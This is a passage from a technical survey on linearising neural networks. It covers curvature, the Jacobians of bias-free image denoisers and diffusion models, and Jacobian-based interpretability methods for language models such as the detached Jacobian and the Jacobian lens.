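| 4 | 0.90 | 0.993 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.985 |

Each extra layer takes the output further from the linear prediction in both chains. But eight layers of the second chain are closer to linear than one layer of the first, because the smaller input weights keep each tanh on the straight part of its curve.

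In a network with many units, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* writes the second derivative of an output exactly, again as a sum over hidden layers. Along any one direction of change in the input, each hidden unit contributes the product of three factors:

- the curvature of its activation at its present value
- the derivative of the output with respect to that unit
- the square of the unit's sensitivity to that change in the input

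A unit adds nothing to the network's curvature at the operating point if its activation has no curvature there, if the output does not depend on the unit, or if the input does not affect it. Adding layers adds more curvature terms, but training determines their sizes and signs. Guaranteed bounds, such as those of Entesari and colleagues, have to use the worst case for every term, so they can grow rapidly with depth while the actual curvature does not.

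Two experiments on classifiers confirm that training has wide latitude here. *Second-Order Provable Defenses* found that ordinary training can give deep networks very large curvature bounds, and that adding the bound to the training objective reduced curvature substantially with little or no loss of performance. Srinivas and colleagues instead changed the components. They normalised the convolutions so that none could stretch its input, limited the stretching by batch normalisation, and introduced an activation with an adjustable bend:

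σ(x) = (1/β) log((1 + e^(βx)) / 2)

When β is very large, this function is a ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Training adjusts β for each layer and penalises large values. If every β were zero, the network would be linear however many layers it had. The trained networks had much lower curvature than standard ones and classified images about as accurately.

These classifiers show that a network's depth doesn't determine its curvature, which makes the 94% figure for the 21-layer deblurring network less surprising. They don't show how linear a good denoiser could be, because they had a different task from the restoration networks. Some nonlinearity evidently helps in denoising photographs, since linearising raised the error in both comparisons.

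### Are shallow networks better models of early vision?

Li and colleagues conclude that deeper networks can perform better on low-level tasks such as theirs and yet be worse models of human vision. They recommend shallow networks for modelling early human vision. In their preprint, Gomez-Villa and colleagues also argue from anatomy that 17 layers are unreasonable for early vision, because a signal passes through only a few stages of cells between the eye's receptors and the primary visual cortex.

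The best evidence for the recommendation is the contrast response, which saturated consistently only with two layers in the main experiment. The distance from the human CSFs is weaker evidence. A matrix did as well as a two-layer network on that measure, so the distance alone would be a reason to use a matrix instead of a network.

One layer of a network may not correspond to one stage of the visual system, as the anatomical argument requires. Each layer in these networks applies fixed filters and then the same nonlinear function to every value, so imitating the retina's contrast gain control may take several layers. In the matching experiment, only the 21-layer network showed any sign of human-like colour contrast, but its architecture and training differed from those of the shallower networks in so many ways that depth may not be the cause.

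In their journal version, Gomez-Villa and colleagues extend their caution to shallow networks. They doubt that fixed filters followed by fixed curves can capture the visual system at any depth, and note that such models explained at most 40% of the variance in primary visual cortex responses in 2005 and only about 50% by 2019.

Changing the training goal may be more promising than changing the number of layers. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* describes a "feature-spreading" problem, in which a network with an undemanding goal spreads its features over all its layers. The network as a whole meets the goal, but no single layer resembles a stage of the visual system. A shallow network has fewer layers to spread its features over, so it may look more biological for that reason alone. A more demanding goal could also limit this spreading in a deep network, but the restoration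 experiments do not test this because they varied depth under a fixed goal.

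## Denoisers linearised at the image they are cleaning

When a network is linearised at a noisy photograph, waves are generally no longer eigenfunctions of its Jacobian, so the network does not have a single gain for each frequency. The Jacobian of a denoiser is still useful. If the denoiser is built from ReLUs and has no additive constants, multiplying the photograph by the Jacobian gives the denoiser's entire output, not just small changes in it. If the denoiser is close to ideal, the Jacobian shows which features of the clean image remain uncertain given the noisy one.

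### Networks without additive constants

Suppose that the layers of a ReLU network multiply by weights but add no constants. For any a above 0, max(0, az) = a max(0, z). Multiplying all the inputs by a therefore multiplies every first-layer output by a, then every second-layer output, and so on to the end:

f(ay) = a f(y)  for a > 0

Skip connections do not affect the argument. Differentiating both sides with respect to a and then setting a = 1 gives

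f(y) = J(y) y

The equation f(y) = J(y) y is exact wherever f is differentiable, which includes every input that leaves no unit exactly at its switching point. If the network had additive constants, the output would be J(y) y plus a remainder that also depends on y.

A small example has two pixels and computes its first output as

y₁ − max(0, (y₁ − 3y₂)/4)

For the input (12, 8), the ReLU is off, the output is 12 and the Jacobian row is (1, 0). For (18, 2), the ReLU is on, the output is 15 and the row is (0.75, 0.75). In both cases, the row times the input equals the output exactly. Doubling (18, 2) to (36, 4) doubles the output to 30.

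The gain of such a network cannot saturate when the whole input is scaled, however nonlinear the network is. But raising the contrast of a grating on a grey background does not scale the whole input, because the background stays the same. In the example, (12, 8) and (18, 2) both have a mean of 10, with contrasts of 0.2 and 0.8. The first output is 2 above the mean for (12, 8) and 5 above it for (18, 2), so the gain falls from 1 to 0.625. The output stops growing relative to the mean at a contrast of 0.5, whatever the mean is.

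These networks generally have no Jacobian at the zero image. For a tiny input εd, the output is ε f(d), so a Jacobian at zero would require J(0) d = f(d) for every d, which holds only if f is linear. The example returns 0 for (ε, −ε) and −ε for (−ε, ε), but a matrix would return outputs that are negatives of each other. A uniform grey image is usually a safe operating point. Since J(ay) = J(y), the gains there are the same at every grey level above zero, unlike those of the earlier two-channel tanh network.

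In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) removed the constants because ordinary denoisers trained on a limited range of noise levels did poorly outside it. The remainder was small within that range but grew rapidly beyond it, and the restored images deteriorated. Without constants, a network trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, still performed at state-of-the-art levels at 90.

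The scaling rule partly explains this. Since f(y) = 9 f(y/9), removing noise of 90 from a photograph is equivalent to removing noise of 10 from a copy with one-ninth of the brightness and contrast. The network therefore has to handle faint images but not unfamiliar noise. Mohan and colleagues caution that their observations do not fully explain why it does this so well.

### Filters that follow the image

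Because f(y) = J(y) y, each row of the Jacobian contains the weights the network uses to average the noisy pixels into one clean pixel. Mohan and colleagues plotted these rows for several architectures, including a 20-layer convolutional network. The weights in each plotted row sum to one, although some are negative. In a smooth area they spread widely, and near an edge they stay mostly on one side of it, so the network averages out noise without blurring the edge. With more noise, the weights spread over a larger area. A Wiener filter also widens as noise increases, but it has the same shape at every pixel.

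They also computed the Jacobian's singular values and vectors for ten images of 40 × 40 pixels with noise of 50. Most of the 1,600 singular values were close to zero. For the others, the input and output patterns were nearly the same, so the Jacobian was approximately symmetric for these patterns. They resembled features of the clean image, while the patterns with singular values near zero were unstructured. The network thus roughly projects the noisy image onto a small set of patterns that depend on the image.

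To measure the size of this set, Mohan and colleagues define the effective dimension

d = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

where the s are the singular values. If the Jacobian were a fixed matrix, d would be the energy of the noise that it lets through, divided by the noise variance σ². A perfect projection onto 50 patterns would have an effective dimension of 50. In the networks, d fell roughly as 1/σ. The sets were also nested, in that those for low noise contained more than 95% of the patterns used at higher noise, and nearly all of the clean image lay within the chosen set.

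If the clean image passes through almost intact, the squared error is mostly leftover noise, σ²d. With d proportional to 1/σ, the squared error is proportional to σ. Doubling σ therefore doubles the squared error, whereas with a projection onto a fixed set of patterns it would quadruple. This calculation is approximate because the Jacobian depends on the noisy image, and therefore on the noise.

A denoiser's effective dimension can fall as noise rises even if the denoiser does not adapt to the image. For photographs with a 1/f² spectrum, the Wiener gain falls to one half at f = 1/σ, and the number of two-dimensional waves below this frequency is proportional to 1/σ². A set of fixed filters, one for each noise level, would therefore lose dimensions even faster, as long as the cut-off stayed within the resolution of the image. The change in patterns from one photograph to another is better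 evidence of adaptation. Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local" because small changes in the input switch units on or off, which changes the matrix.

### The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser

The ideal denoiser averages the clean images x that could have produced the noisy image y, weighted by their probability given y. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every pixel, the weight of a clean image is its prior probability p(x) times exp(−|y − x|²/2σ²). Changing the noisy pixel y_j changes the logarithm of the exponential factor at the rate (x_j − y_j)/σ².

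Now differentiate the average of x_i. The weights have to keep adding up to one, so the derivative of the average is the covariance between x_i and the rate at which the logarithm of the weight changes:

∂f_i/∂y_j = Cov(x_i, (x_j − y_j)/σ² | y)

Given y, the term y_j is a constant and drops out of the covariance. This leaves

J(y) = Cov(x | y) / σ²

*Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) derives the same identity from the second derivatives of the noisy images' log density, and traces the method to a 1961 paper by Koichi Miyasawa. The identity holds in the earlier one-pixel example, where the clean value is −1 or 1 and the noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser there is tanh y, and its slope, 1 − tanh² y, equals the variance of the clean value given y.

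A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the ideal Jacobian has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its singular values equal its eigenvalues. The leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the clean image is most uncertain. If the clean image's component in some direction is certain, the denoiser can ignore the input in that direction, and the eigenvalue is zero.

An eigenvalue can also exceed 1. In the earlier example of a clean value that is 0 with probability 8/9 and otherwise −3 or 3, a noisy value of 2.42 makes 0 and 3 almost equally likely. Given that noisy value, the clean value has a variance of 2.25, so the denoiser has a slope of 2.25. A small change in the input changes the probabilities of 0 and 3 enough to move the output by more than the input moved.

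In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) found eigenvalues of this size in a trained network. The ideal denoiser equals y plus σ² times the gradient of log p(y), where p(y) is now the density of the noisy images. Their network learns log p(y), and they compute the denoiser from its gradient, so the Jacobian is exactly symmetric. For one small photograph with a noise level of 50, the three largest eigenvalues were 2.71, 2.16 and 2.03, and their eigenvectors showed large-scale features of the picture. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues closest to zero looked like noise.

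Thiry and Guth left out the additive constants and applied the rule f(y) = J(y) y to this network, but the proof for ReLU networks does not cover it. The network uses the GELU activation, which is curved near zero, and a normalisation step that divides by the size of the signal. Multiplying the input of either operation by a does not multiply its output by a.

The identity also implies that the ideal denoiser's average squared error is σ² times the average sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. In the one-pixel example with tanh, the average slope is 0.45, so the error is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the best linear denoiser.

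This formula adds up the eigenvalues, while the effective dimension adds up their squares. For Gaussian images, a direction with gain λ contributes λσ² to the error, of which λ²σ² comes from noise that gets through and λ(1 − λ)σ² from the part of the image that the denoiser removes. At a gain of 0.5, leftover noise accounts for only half of the error. The approximation used by Mohan and colleagues works best when most gains are close to 0 or 1.

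A related formula shows why training favours small eigenvalues even before a denoiser is ideal. Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove, with the same integration by parts as in Stein's lemma, that for N pixels

error = average of [ 2σ² × (sum of eigenvalues of J) + |y − f(y)|² − Nσ² ]

The clean image does not appear on the right-hand side. A network can lower the first term by responding to fewer directions, but the second term rises if the network discards too much of the image.

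### When the eigenvectors are waves

If the clean images are Gaussian, seeing y changes the average of the possible clean images but not the spread around it. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) gives the resulting Jacobian as

J = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean images. The matrix is the same at every operating point. If the images also have the same statistics at every position on a ring, J is a convolution, like the earlier regression maps. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a paper on training robots, shows that the Fourier transform of its filter is the Wiener gain. For such images, the ideal denoiser therefore has a transfer function that holds at every input, including noisy photographs.

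For other images, an ideal denoiser can depart from this description because the images are not Gaussian or because their statistics vary with position. Comparing Jacobians at several inputs can separate these causes. If the images are Gaussian but their statistics vary with position, as when the eyes are always in the same place in a portrait, the eigenvectors may not be waves, but they are the same for every image. The ideal Jacobian changes with the input only if the images are non-Gaussian. An eigenvalue above 1 also indicates non-Gaussian structure, because every Gaussian gain has the form S/(S + σ²), which is below 1.

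How far denoisers depart from linear behaviour depends on the noise level. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) found that a linear, Gaussian formula predicts trained image denoisers well at high noise. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the Gaussian denoiser also reproduces the coarse structure of generated images, but a substantial nonlinear gap remains at intermediate noise. The survey adds that for aligned faces the linear Wiener filter uses distant pixels, as trained networks do, so the use of distant pixels need not indicate nonlinearity.

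### Waves that bend along contours

Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied denoisers for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. They used a UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, and removed its additive constants. The network had 7.6 million weights, and they trained it on up to 100,000 face photographs of 80 × 80 pixels.

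They first checked that the network had learned something general about faces. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100 photographs or fewer reproduced their own training images. When trained on 100,000 photographs each, with none in common, two networks generated nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise.

The eigenvectors of the second kind of network oscillate, but their shape depends on the face in the picture. Some oscillate along the outline of the face, and others fill smooth areas such as the cheeks or the background. Eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues oscillate at higher frequencies, much as the Wiener gain decreases with frequency. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these eigenvectors geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. Most of the clean image's energy lies in the few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the network can suppress the rest while losing little of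 the image.

Nobody knows the ideal denoiser for faces, so they also trained networks on artificial images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours. A number α describes how smooth the regions and contours are. Mathematicians had already shown that harmonic patterns of a similar kind, called bandlets, are close to optimal for these images. When one sorts an image's bandlet coefficients by size, the square of the k-th coefficient falls as 1/k^(α+1). The number of coefficients that stand out from the noise is then proportional to σ^(−2/(α+1)). Each of them adds about σ² to the error, so the best possible squared error falls as

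σ^(2α/(α+1))

With α = 1, for example, the error is proportional to σ, and with α = 4 it is proportional to σ^1.6. The errors of the trained networks followed these rates closely, and their eigenvectors were harmonic patterns in the two regions and along the boundary. When α = 1, the number of useful coefficients is proportional to 1/σ, and the effective dimension fell at the same rate in the photographs that Mohan and colleagues studied.

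### Images for which harmonics are not the best basis

Harmonic eigenvectors could come from the images or from the network. To find out which, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on very simple sets of images, for which the ideal denoiser needs only a few directions when the noise is weak.

One set contained disks that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. Near any one disk, the other possible images lie along five directions, one for each kind of change. The ideal denoiser keeps these five directions and removes the other 6,395, which leaves an error of 5σ². The trained network's first five eigenvectors closely matched the ideal ones, but the network also kept harmonic patterns on the background and along the edge of the disk, which let through unnecessary noise. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise became weaker,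 so the error fell more slowly than σ².

Two other sets gave similar results.

| Training images | Directions the ideal denoiser keeps at low noise | Extra directions the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| disks | 5 | harmonics on the background and along the edge |
| one face at different intensities | 1 | two-dimensional harmonics |
| one sine wave with different phases and intensities | 2 | further harmonic patterns |

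The ideal gain in every extra direction is zero, so the network's harmonic patterns in those directions must come from the network itself or its training, not from the images. The effect does not require striding, because it appeared in the experiments with the single face and the sine wave, which used a 21-layer network that keeps every sample.

In another test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of all the faces in the same random order. This makes no difference to an ideal denoiser, which could unscramble each face, clean it and scramble it again. The trained network did much worse than on ordinary faces, but its eigenvectors, once unscrambled, still showed harmonics that followed the face, though they were noisier and less well aligned with it. Convolutions have no built-in bias towards patterns that look smooth only after unscrambling, so some of the harmonic structure must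 come from the images.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that the convolutions produce the waves and the ReLUs adapt them to the picture. The earlier proof for uniform images makes this plausible. Inside a large smooth region, the network's input is roughly the same at every position apart from the noise, so its Jacobian may be close to a convolution there, while an edge breaks this translation symmetry. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not formally define the class of patterns, and have no theorem that predicts the eigenvectors for a given image.

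The result may not extend to transformers. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, found harmonic eigenvectors in a standard colour UNet trained on 100,000 images, but only sparse, random-looking ones in a diffusion transformer that required about as much computation. Yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the transformer had a smaller gap than the UNet between its performance on training images and on new ones. A denoiser can therefore generalise without harmonic eigenvectors. An and colleagues instead found that, with more training images, each position in the transformer drew mainly on nearby positions. Restricting the early layers to nearby positions reduced the gap further.

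The comparison is less direct because these networks predict the noise instead of the clean image, so the Jacobian of their output is (I − J)/σ. It has the same eigenvectors as J, but the directions that the denoiser suppresses most have the largest eigenvalues. Many of those eigenvalues are nearly equal, which makes their eigenvectors poorly defined. The same procedure did find harmonics in the UNet, so this problem may not explain the difference, but the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of J would be a fairer test.

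Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, looked for preferences that come from the architecture alone. They trained many copies of a UNet, each on images that were all multiples of a single pattern. The copies trained on low-frequency patterns did worse than those trained on patterns confined to a small area, so this UNet has no simple preference for smooth waves. The default method of enlarging the image also made the network's response to a central spot asymmetrical. Floros and colleagues propose predicting such preferences from the outputs of networks with random weights, a method that would also apply to transformers.

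### Eigenvalues and the quality of generated images

Graikos and colleagues used the Jacobian to compare three image generators: a small transformer (SiT-S), a large one (SiT-XL), and a version of SiT-XL trained with representation alignment as an additional objective. All three were trained on ImageNet and worked on compressed image codes instead of pixels. Each test input was a mixture tx + (1 − t)ε of an image code x and Gaussian noise ε. At each of 19 values of t, they used block power iteration to estimate the Jacobian's ten leading eigenvalues for 100 images.

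The eigenvalues were smallest for SiT-S, larger for SiT-XL and largest for SiT-XL with the additional objective, the same order as their image quality. The differences were clearest in the early and middle stages of generation, when there is still a lot of noise. The denoising error did not separate the models. Repeating the calculation with 20 eigenvectors and 20 rounds gave the same order.

These results are compatible because ten directions are a small part of the whole. In an ideal denoiser, the sum of all the eigenvalues determines the error. Two models can have similar errors but different leading eigenvalues if the other eigenvalues compensate, or if the models depart from the ideal in different ways. Moving the noisy input along one of SiT-S's leading eigenvectors changed the denoised picture only slightly, which may reflect its small eigenvalues, while the larger models produced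 sharper and more meaningful variations.

The finite-difference step was 1, so these eigenvalues are average responses over that distance, not exact derivatives. The noise in the direction of the step has a standard deviation of 1 − t, so the step is 1.7 standard deviations long at t = 0.4 and 20 at t = 0.95. A denoiser's slope can change a lot over such distances, as it did for tanh. The ranking of the three models could still be right because they all had the same step, but the sizes of the eigenvalues are uncertain, especially at low noise.

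To test whether the eigenvalues affect image quality, Graikos and colleagues trained new models with an extra loss term. The network denoises each image a second time with its input shifted a distance δ in a direction v. If r is the original error, the second error is approximately r + δJv, where J is the network's Jacobian, so the choice of v determines how training changes J.

With v = −r, the second error is smallest when Jr = r/δ, meaning that the network has a gain of 1/δ in the direction of its own error. For an ideal denoiser, the covariance of r is Cov(x | y), so most of r's energy lies along the leading eigenvectors, and training mainly raises the leading eigenvalues. In the ImageNet experiments, the target was a multiple of the current gain in the direction of r. With a random v, the extra term penalises the sum of squared singular values, which is the effective dimension defined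 by Mohan and colleagues.

The table gives the results for SiT-S. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

| Extra term | FID | Ten leading eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.78 | baseline |
| error direction, target 3 times the current gain | 58.88 | larger |
| error direction, target 5 times | 54.43 | larger |
| error direction, target 10 times | 56.75 | larger |
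| random direction, weak | 56.07 | unchanged |
| random direction, strong | 63.19 | smaller in one test |
| error direction (5 times) and weak random direction | 52.43 | larger |

The error-based term also improved FID from 41.12 to 36.82 for a larger transformer and from 60.76 to 55.10 for a UNet. Graikos and colleagues conclude that a good generator responds strongly in the directions that matter for the image and weakly in the others.

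The leading eigenvalues are not the only cause of better FID, because the weak random term improved it by 3.7 points without changing them. The advantage of larger eigenvalues also shrank under guidance, a common technique that strengthens the effect of the requested category on the image. With mild guidance, the FID was 30.56 for the baseline, 29.19 with the error-based term and 27.73 with the weak random one. Graikos and colleagues point out that a model that memorised one image per category could have a huge eigenvalue and still generate poor images.

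The extra term may also help in ways unrelated to the eigenvalues. Moving the input against the error adds some of the clean image to the input, so the network trains on a second, easier set of inputs. When Graikos and colleagues tried to change the Jacobian's response to the error directly, without a second denoising task, training was unstable and the FID was about 65, worse than with no extra term. The experiments therefore show that training methods designed to change the spectrum can improve a generator, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the change in the spectrum.

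## Linear maps of language models

Linearising a language model does not give it a transfer function, because its input has no frequency axis like that of an image. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, each embedding contains 3,072 numbers. The order of these numbers has no meaning, whereas neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of a scene. Reordering the numbers, and rearranging the weights to match, would not change any text the model produces, so a wave along the list would be an arbitrary pattern. Text can be shifted by whole tokens, but a sentence, unlike a uniform image, changes when it is shifted, so the proof that waves are eigenfunctions fails, as it does for a photograph.

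Researchers use singular vectors in place of waves. Each singular value of a Jacobian has an input vector and an output vector, and researchers can label either one with the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to it. Gains are harder to compare across networks this way, because singular vectors differ from one matrix to the next, whereas all shift-invariant networks share the same waves. The token labels are also open to interpretation, while a wave has a definite frequency.

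### The detached Jacobian

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extends the exact linear form of bias-free denoisers to transformer language models. Many open models also lack additive constants, but they contain three operations that those denoisers do not have in the same form. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of its size. A gated activation multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. Attention averages information from the tokens so far, with weights that depend on those tokens.

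Each operation is a product, and Golden holds one factor at its current value before differentiating.

| Operation | Factor held fixed | Factor left free |
|---|---|---|
| normalisation, x divided by its size | the size of x | x |
| gated activation, Swish(Wx) times Zx | Swish(Wx) | Zx |
| attention, weights times Vx | the weights | Vx |

W, Z and V are matrices learned in training, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of ReLU. The result is the detached Jacobian, named after the software command that makes automatic differentiation treat a value as a constant. It consists of one matrix J⁺ for each token, and

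y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ

where the x are the embeddings of the tokens and y is the list of numbers from which the model derives the next token. Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole text.

Normalisation shows how this matrix differs from the ordinary Jacobian. The list (3, 4) has a root-mean-square size of 3.54, so it becomes (0.85, 1.13). With the size held fixed, normalisation is multiplication by 1/3.54, which gives the same output. The ordinary Jacobian, which predicts how the output changes with the input, turns (3, 4) into (0, 0) because scaling the list up does not change the normalised result.

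One example of a gated unit is Swish(x₁) times x₂. At the input (1, 2), Swish(1) is 0.731 and the output is 1.462. Holding Swish(x₁) fixed gives the row (0, 0.731), which reproduces the output exactly. The ordinary Jacobian is (1.855, 0.731). The two rows predict the following effects of a small change in the input.

| Change in input | Actual change in output | Ordinary Jacobian | Detached Jacobian |
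|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ rises by 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0 |
| x₂ rises by 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.073 |

The detached Jacobian attributes the whole output to x₂, although the output is two and a half times as sensitive to x₁. The same problem occurs in attention, where the detached Jacobian gives no weight to a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word.

The result also depends on which factor one holds fixed. Swish(x₁) is x₁ times another factor, so one could leave x₁ free and fix everything else. The row would then be (1.462, 0), which also reproduces the output but attributes all of it to x₁. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² maps x to y, so an exact match at one input is easy to obtain and is weak evidence of how a network works. The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary matrix because it is built from the model's weights,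 attention patterns and gate values.

Golden describes gated activations as homogeneous, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output. This is true only while the gating factor is held fixed. In Swish itself, the factor grows with the input, so Swish(2) is 1.76, more than twice Swish(1), which is 0.73.

### Reconstruction error and rank

Golden applied the method to six families of open models (Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2). The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the main example was the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The error, measured as the standard deviation of the difference between the linear map's output and the model's output, divided by the standard deviation of the model's output, was about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. A later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear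 Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The error shrinks as precision increases, as one would expect if it came from rounding alone.

A few singular values of each matrix were much larger than the rest. For Llama 3.2 3B, which continued the prompt with "most", the leading output patterns were closest to plausible next words such as "most" and "one". The input patterns were closest to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it. Golden also computed the matrix from the input to each layer. The patterns from early layers were unintelligible. At layer 11 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, the leading patterns began to turn towards those of the final layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which continued the prompt with "Golden", the words closest to the patterns changed over the middle layers from general words about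 bridges to places around San Francisco, but they were mixed with many fragments of computer code.

Golden measures the number of important patterns by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank fell steadily with depth, and Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation. But the accuracy of that approximation also depends on the input. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1, which gives a stable rank of 1.01. If the input has a component of 0.01 along the first input pattern and 1 along the second, the output has components of 0.1 and 1, so nearly all of it comes through the smaller singular value. Rebuilding the output from the leading patterns alone would test the conclusion directly.

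In a pilot experiment, Golden computed the matrix for "The Golden Gate" up to a middle layer, multiplied the embeddings of a different prompt by it, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Gemma 3 12B, given a prompt about visiting New York, mentioned a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". The matrix evidently carries information about its original prompt, but the experiment applied it far from the input where it is exact.

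Golden states explicitly that the match holds only at the input where the matrix is computed, and that the detached Jacobian can be extremely different a short distance away. Golden considers this less important for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens, never points between them. But many experiments alter the activity in a middle layer, which can take any value. Working out what would happen if a word were different also requires a matrix that predicts the effects of changes, which the detached Jacobian does not do even for very small changes.

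### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use ordinary Jacobians but average them over many texts. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A small change at position t in layer ℓ can affect the last layer at the same position and at every later one. The average effect is

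J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h is the residual stream. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts. To read the activity in layer ℓ, one multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalises the result, and applies the model's own final matrix, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers call this procedure the Jacobian lens.

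An older method, the logit lens, uses the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ. The two methods agree in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens does, but both are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Another method, the tuned lens, fits a matrix to predict the model's output, so it resembles a regression map. On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of that step.

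Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, given by a row of the final matrix multiplied by J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activity lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant". They then swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged, which changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

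Across 50 such questions, exchanging the intermediate concepts produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The exchange could be inserting the new answer directly if the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers. Exchanging the concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

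They also tested how much of a concept the lens captures. They estimated each concept's direction without the lens, by averaging activity over prompts about the concept, and then split that direction into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance in an experiment where the model named an item it had been told to think of, and about 10% to 15% in an experiment with two-step questions. The table gives the share of trials in which an exchange succeeded. An exchange succeeded in the first experiment if the new item reached the model's top five outputs, and in the second if the new answer came first.

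| What they exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| lens part of the estimated direction | 59% | 61% |
| remainder | 5% | 28% |
| remainder, with the lens components held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The low scores in the last row suggest that the remainder works mostly by changing the lens components in later layers. The first experiment is less surprising than the second because the lens selects directions by their effect on output tokens, and naming an item is such an effect.

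Other computations did not depend on the lens directions. When the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while the model was answering questions about a Spanish passage, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also tested whether one exchange, such as France for China, would work for several questions, including those about capitals and languages. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which were only weakly present in the lens before the exchange.

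These experiments test the directions that the averaged Jacobian supplies, not its accuracy as a linear map, because the real nonlinear layers compute the answer after each exchange. The exchanges are also large changes, and an average Jacobian could give a useful direction but a very inaccurate estimate of how much the output will change. Combinations of lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream, so a readout leaves out most of the activity.

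One outside reviewer invited by Anthropic to comment on the work found the exchanges in multi-step questions persuasive, but considers the lens an approximation that will miss concepts without a token of their own and sometimes show concepts that are not there. It should therefore be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. The reviewer also suggests why Jacobians work better here than regression. Regression captures the fact that "spider" in a middle layer tends to precede "eight" in the last one, whatever connects them. The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change in the activity, which is unlikely to make later layers compute such associations.

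The reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with only 25 texts of 128 tokens each. So few texts may be enough because each one provides about 8,000 pairs of positions to average over. Including later positions also seems to matter, since versions of the lens that used only the current position did little better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison.

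### What averaging keeps and discards

The average of several Jacobians can be unlike any of them. For example, 90° rotations to the left and to the right both preserve the length of every input, but their average turns every input into zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) compared the singular values of individual and averaged Jacobians in four open language models and found that the averages did not resemble typical individual Jacobians.

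To describe what survives, they consider a small change in some direction v and define three quantities:

- the magnitude a, the average size of the response
- the lag coherence ρ_τ, the share of that size that remains after averaging over later positions in the same text
- the context coherence ρ_c, the share of the result that remains after averaging over texts

The length of the averaged Jacobian's response is exactly a × ρ_τ × ρ_c, where a is the average size of the individual responses, ρ_τ is the lag coherence and ρ_c is the context coherence. For example, if the responses at the next two positions are 4 and 2 in one text, and 1 and −3 in another, their average size is 2.5. The averages within the texts are 3 and −1, which have an average size of 2, so the lag coherence is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1 / 2 = 0.5. The product is 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5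 = 1, which matches the overall average.

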